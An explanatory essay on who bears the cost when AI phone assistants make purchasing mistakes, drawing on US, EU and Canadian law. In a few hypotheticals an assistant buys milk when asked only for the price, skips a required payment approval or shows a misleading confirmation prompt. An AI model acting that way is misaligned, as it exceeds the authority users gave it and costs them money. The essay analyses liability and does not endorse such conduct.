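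In most of the United States, a program can form a valid contract even if nobody reviewed or knew about what it did. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows this for "electronic agents", which it defines as programs that can start an action or respond without a person's review. The federal E-SIGN Act adds the condition that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds. A user who asks Gemini to buy milk and gets the wrong brand will have trouble denying that the purchase is attributable to them. Attribution is more doubtful if the user only asked for the price and Gemini bought the milk anyway.

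The model law also lets individuals avoid being bound by some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent. They must have had no chance to prevent or correct the error, and they must report it promptly, return what they received and not benefit from it. This rule suits someone who types 12 instead of 2 on a website with no review page. It fits assistants' mistakes poorly, because the law refers to an error "made by the individual", and these errors are made by the individual's software. Most shops also show a review page, which gives the assistant a chance to correct the order even if it skips the page.

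In the European Union, consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so it rarely matters who made the mistake. But the right doesn't cover rides, food that spoils quickly, or hotel rooms and event tickets for fixed dates. These are among the things people most want an assistant to order. US federal law gives no general right to return online purchases, so buyers there depend on state law and the shop's policy.

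US rules limit a consumer's loss from unauthorised electronic transfers, often to $50 or less if they report the problem promptly. A transfer is unauthorised if someone else starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. However, the rules exclude transfers by a person the consumer gave their card or password to, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. A bank could argue that connecting an assistant to a payment app is much like handing over a card or password. The user could reply that the assistant isn't a person, and that they gave it permission only to fill a cart, not to pay.

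Whether the user confirmed the payment matters a lot. If they approved a $55 car after asking for the $38 one, they authorised the payment, and their dispute is with the ride company or the assistant's maker. If the assistant skipped the approval, their case is stronger. Under EU law, if the payer didn't consent, the bank normally has to refund the payment by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used the payer's card or app doesn't necessarily prove consent, which helps a user whose own phone sent the payment. In either system, a clear log of what the assistant showed and what the user tapped could decide the case.

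Contract terms that make the user responsible for an assistant's mistakes don't always protect the company that makes it, because EU and British law can strip unfair terms in consumer contracts of their effect. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers the destruction of private data, and companies can't exclude that liability by contract. The claimant generally has to show that the product was defective, and has little to claim if a free backup restores the files. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money spent on an unwanted pizza.

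When the US Federal Trade Commission announced a series of AI cases in September 2024, Lina Khan, then its chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The cases concerned deceptive or unfair business practices, so they are relevant to a company that exaggerates its assistant's reliability, but they don't establish who pays for an honest mistake.

In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website to serve customers. With a phone assistant, the user gives the instruction while Google or another company supplies and runs the model, so both could count as the party responsible for it.

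The case for making users pay for mistakes is that they choose the task, benefit from it and can refuse to confirm it. If companies paid for every regretted purchase, some people would also blame the assistant for things they had wanted at the time. But the company, unlike its users, can inspect the model and correct a tendency to tap the wrong item, and it can spread the cost of rare errors across millions of customers. Blaming users for not watching a task that runs in the background is also awkward.

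It would be reasonable for users to pay for purchases they confirmed after seeing the correct item and price, and for the company to pay when its assistant bought something without the required approval or showed a misleading confirmation prompt. Applying this rule would require a record of the exact confirmation prompt, stored where neither the user nor the company could alter it.
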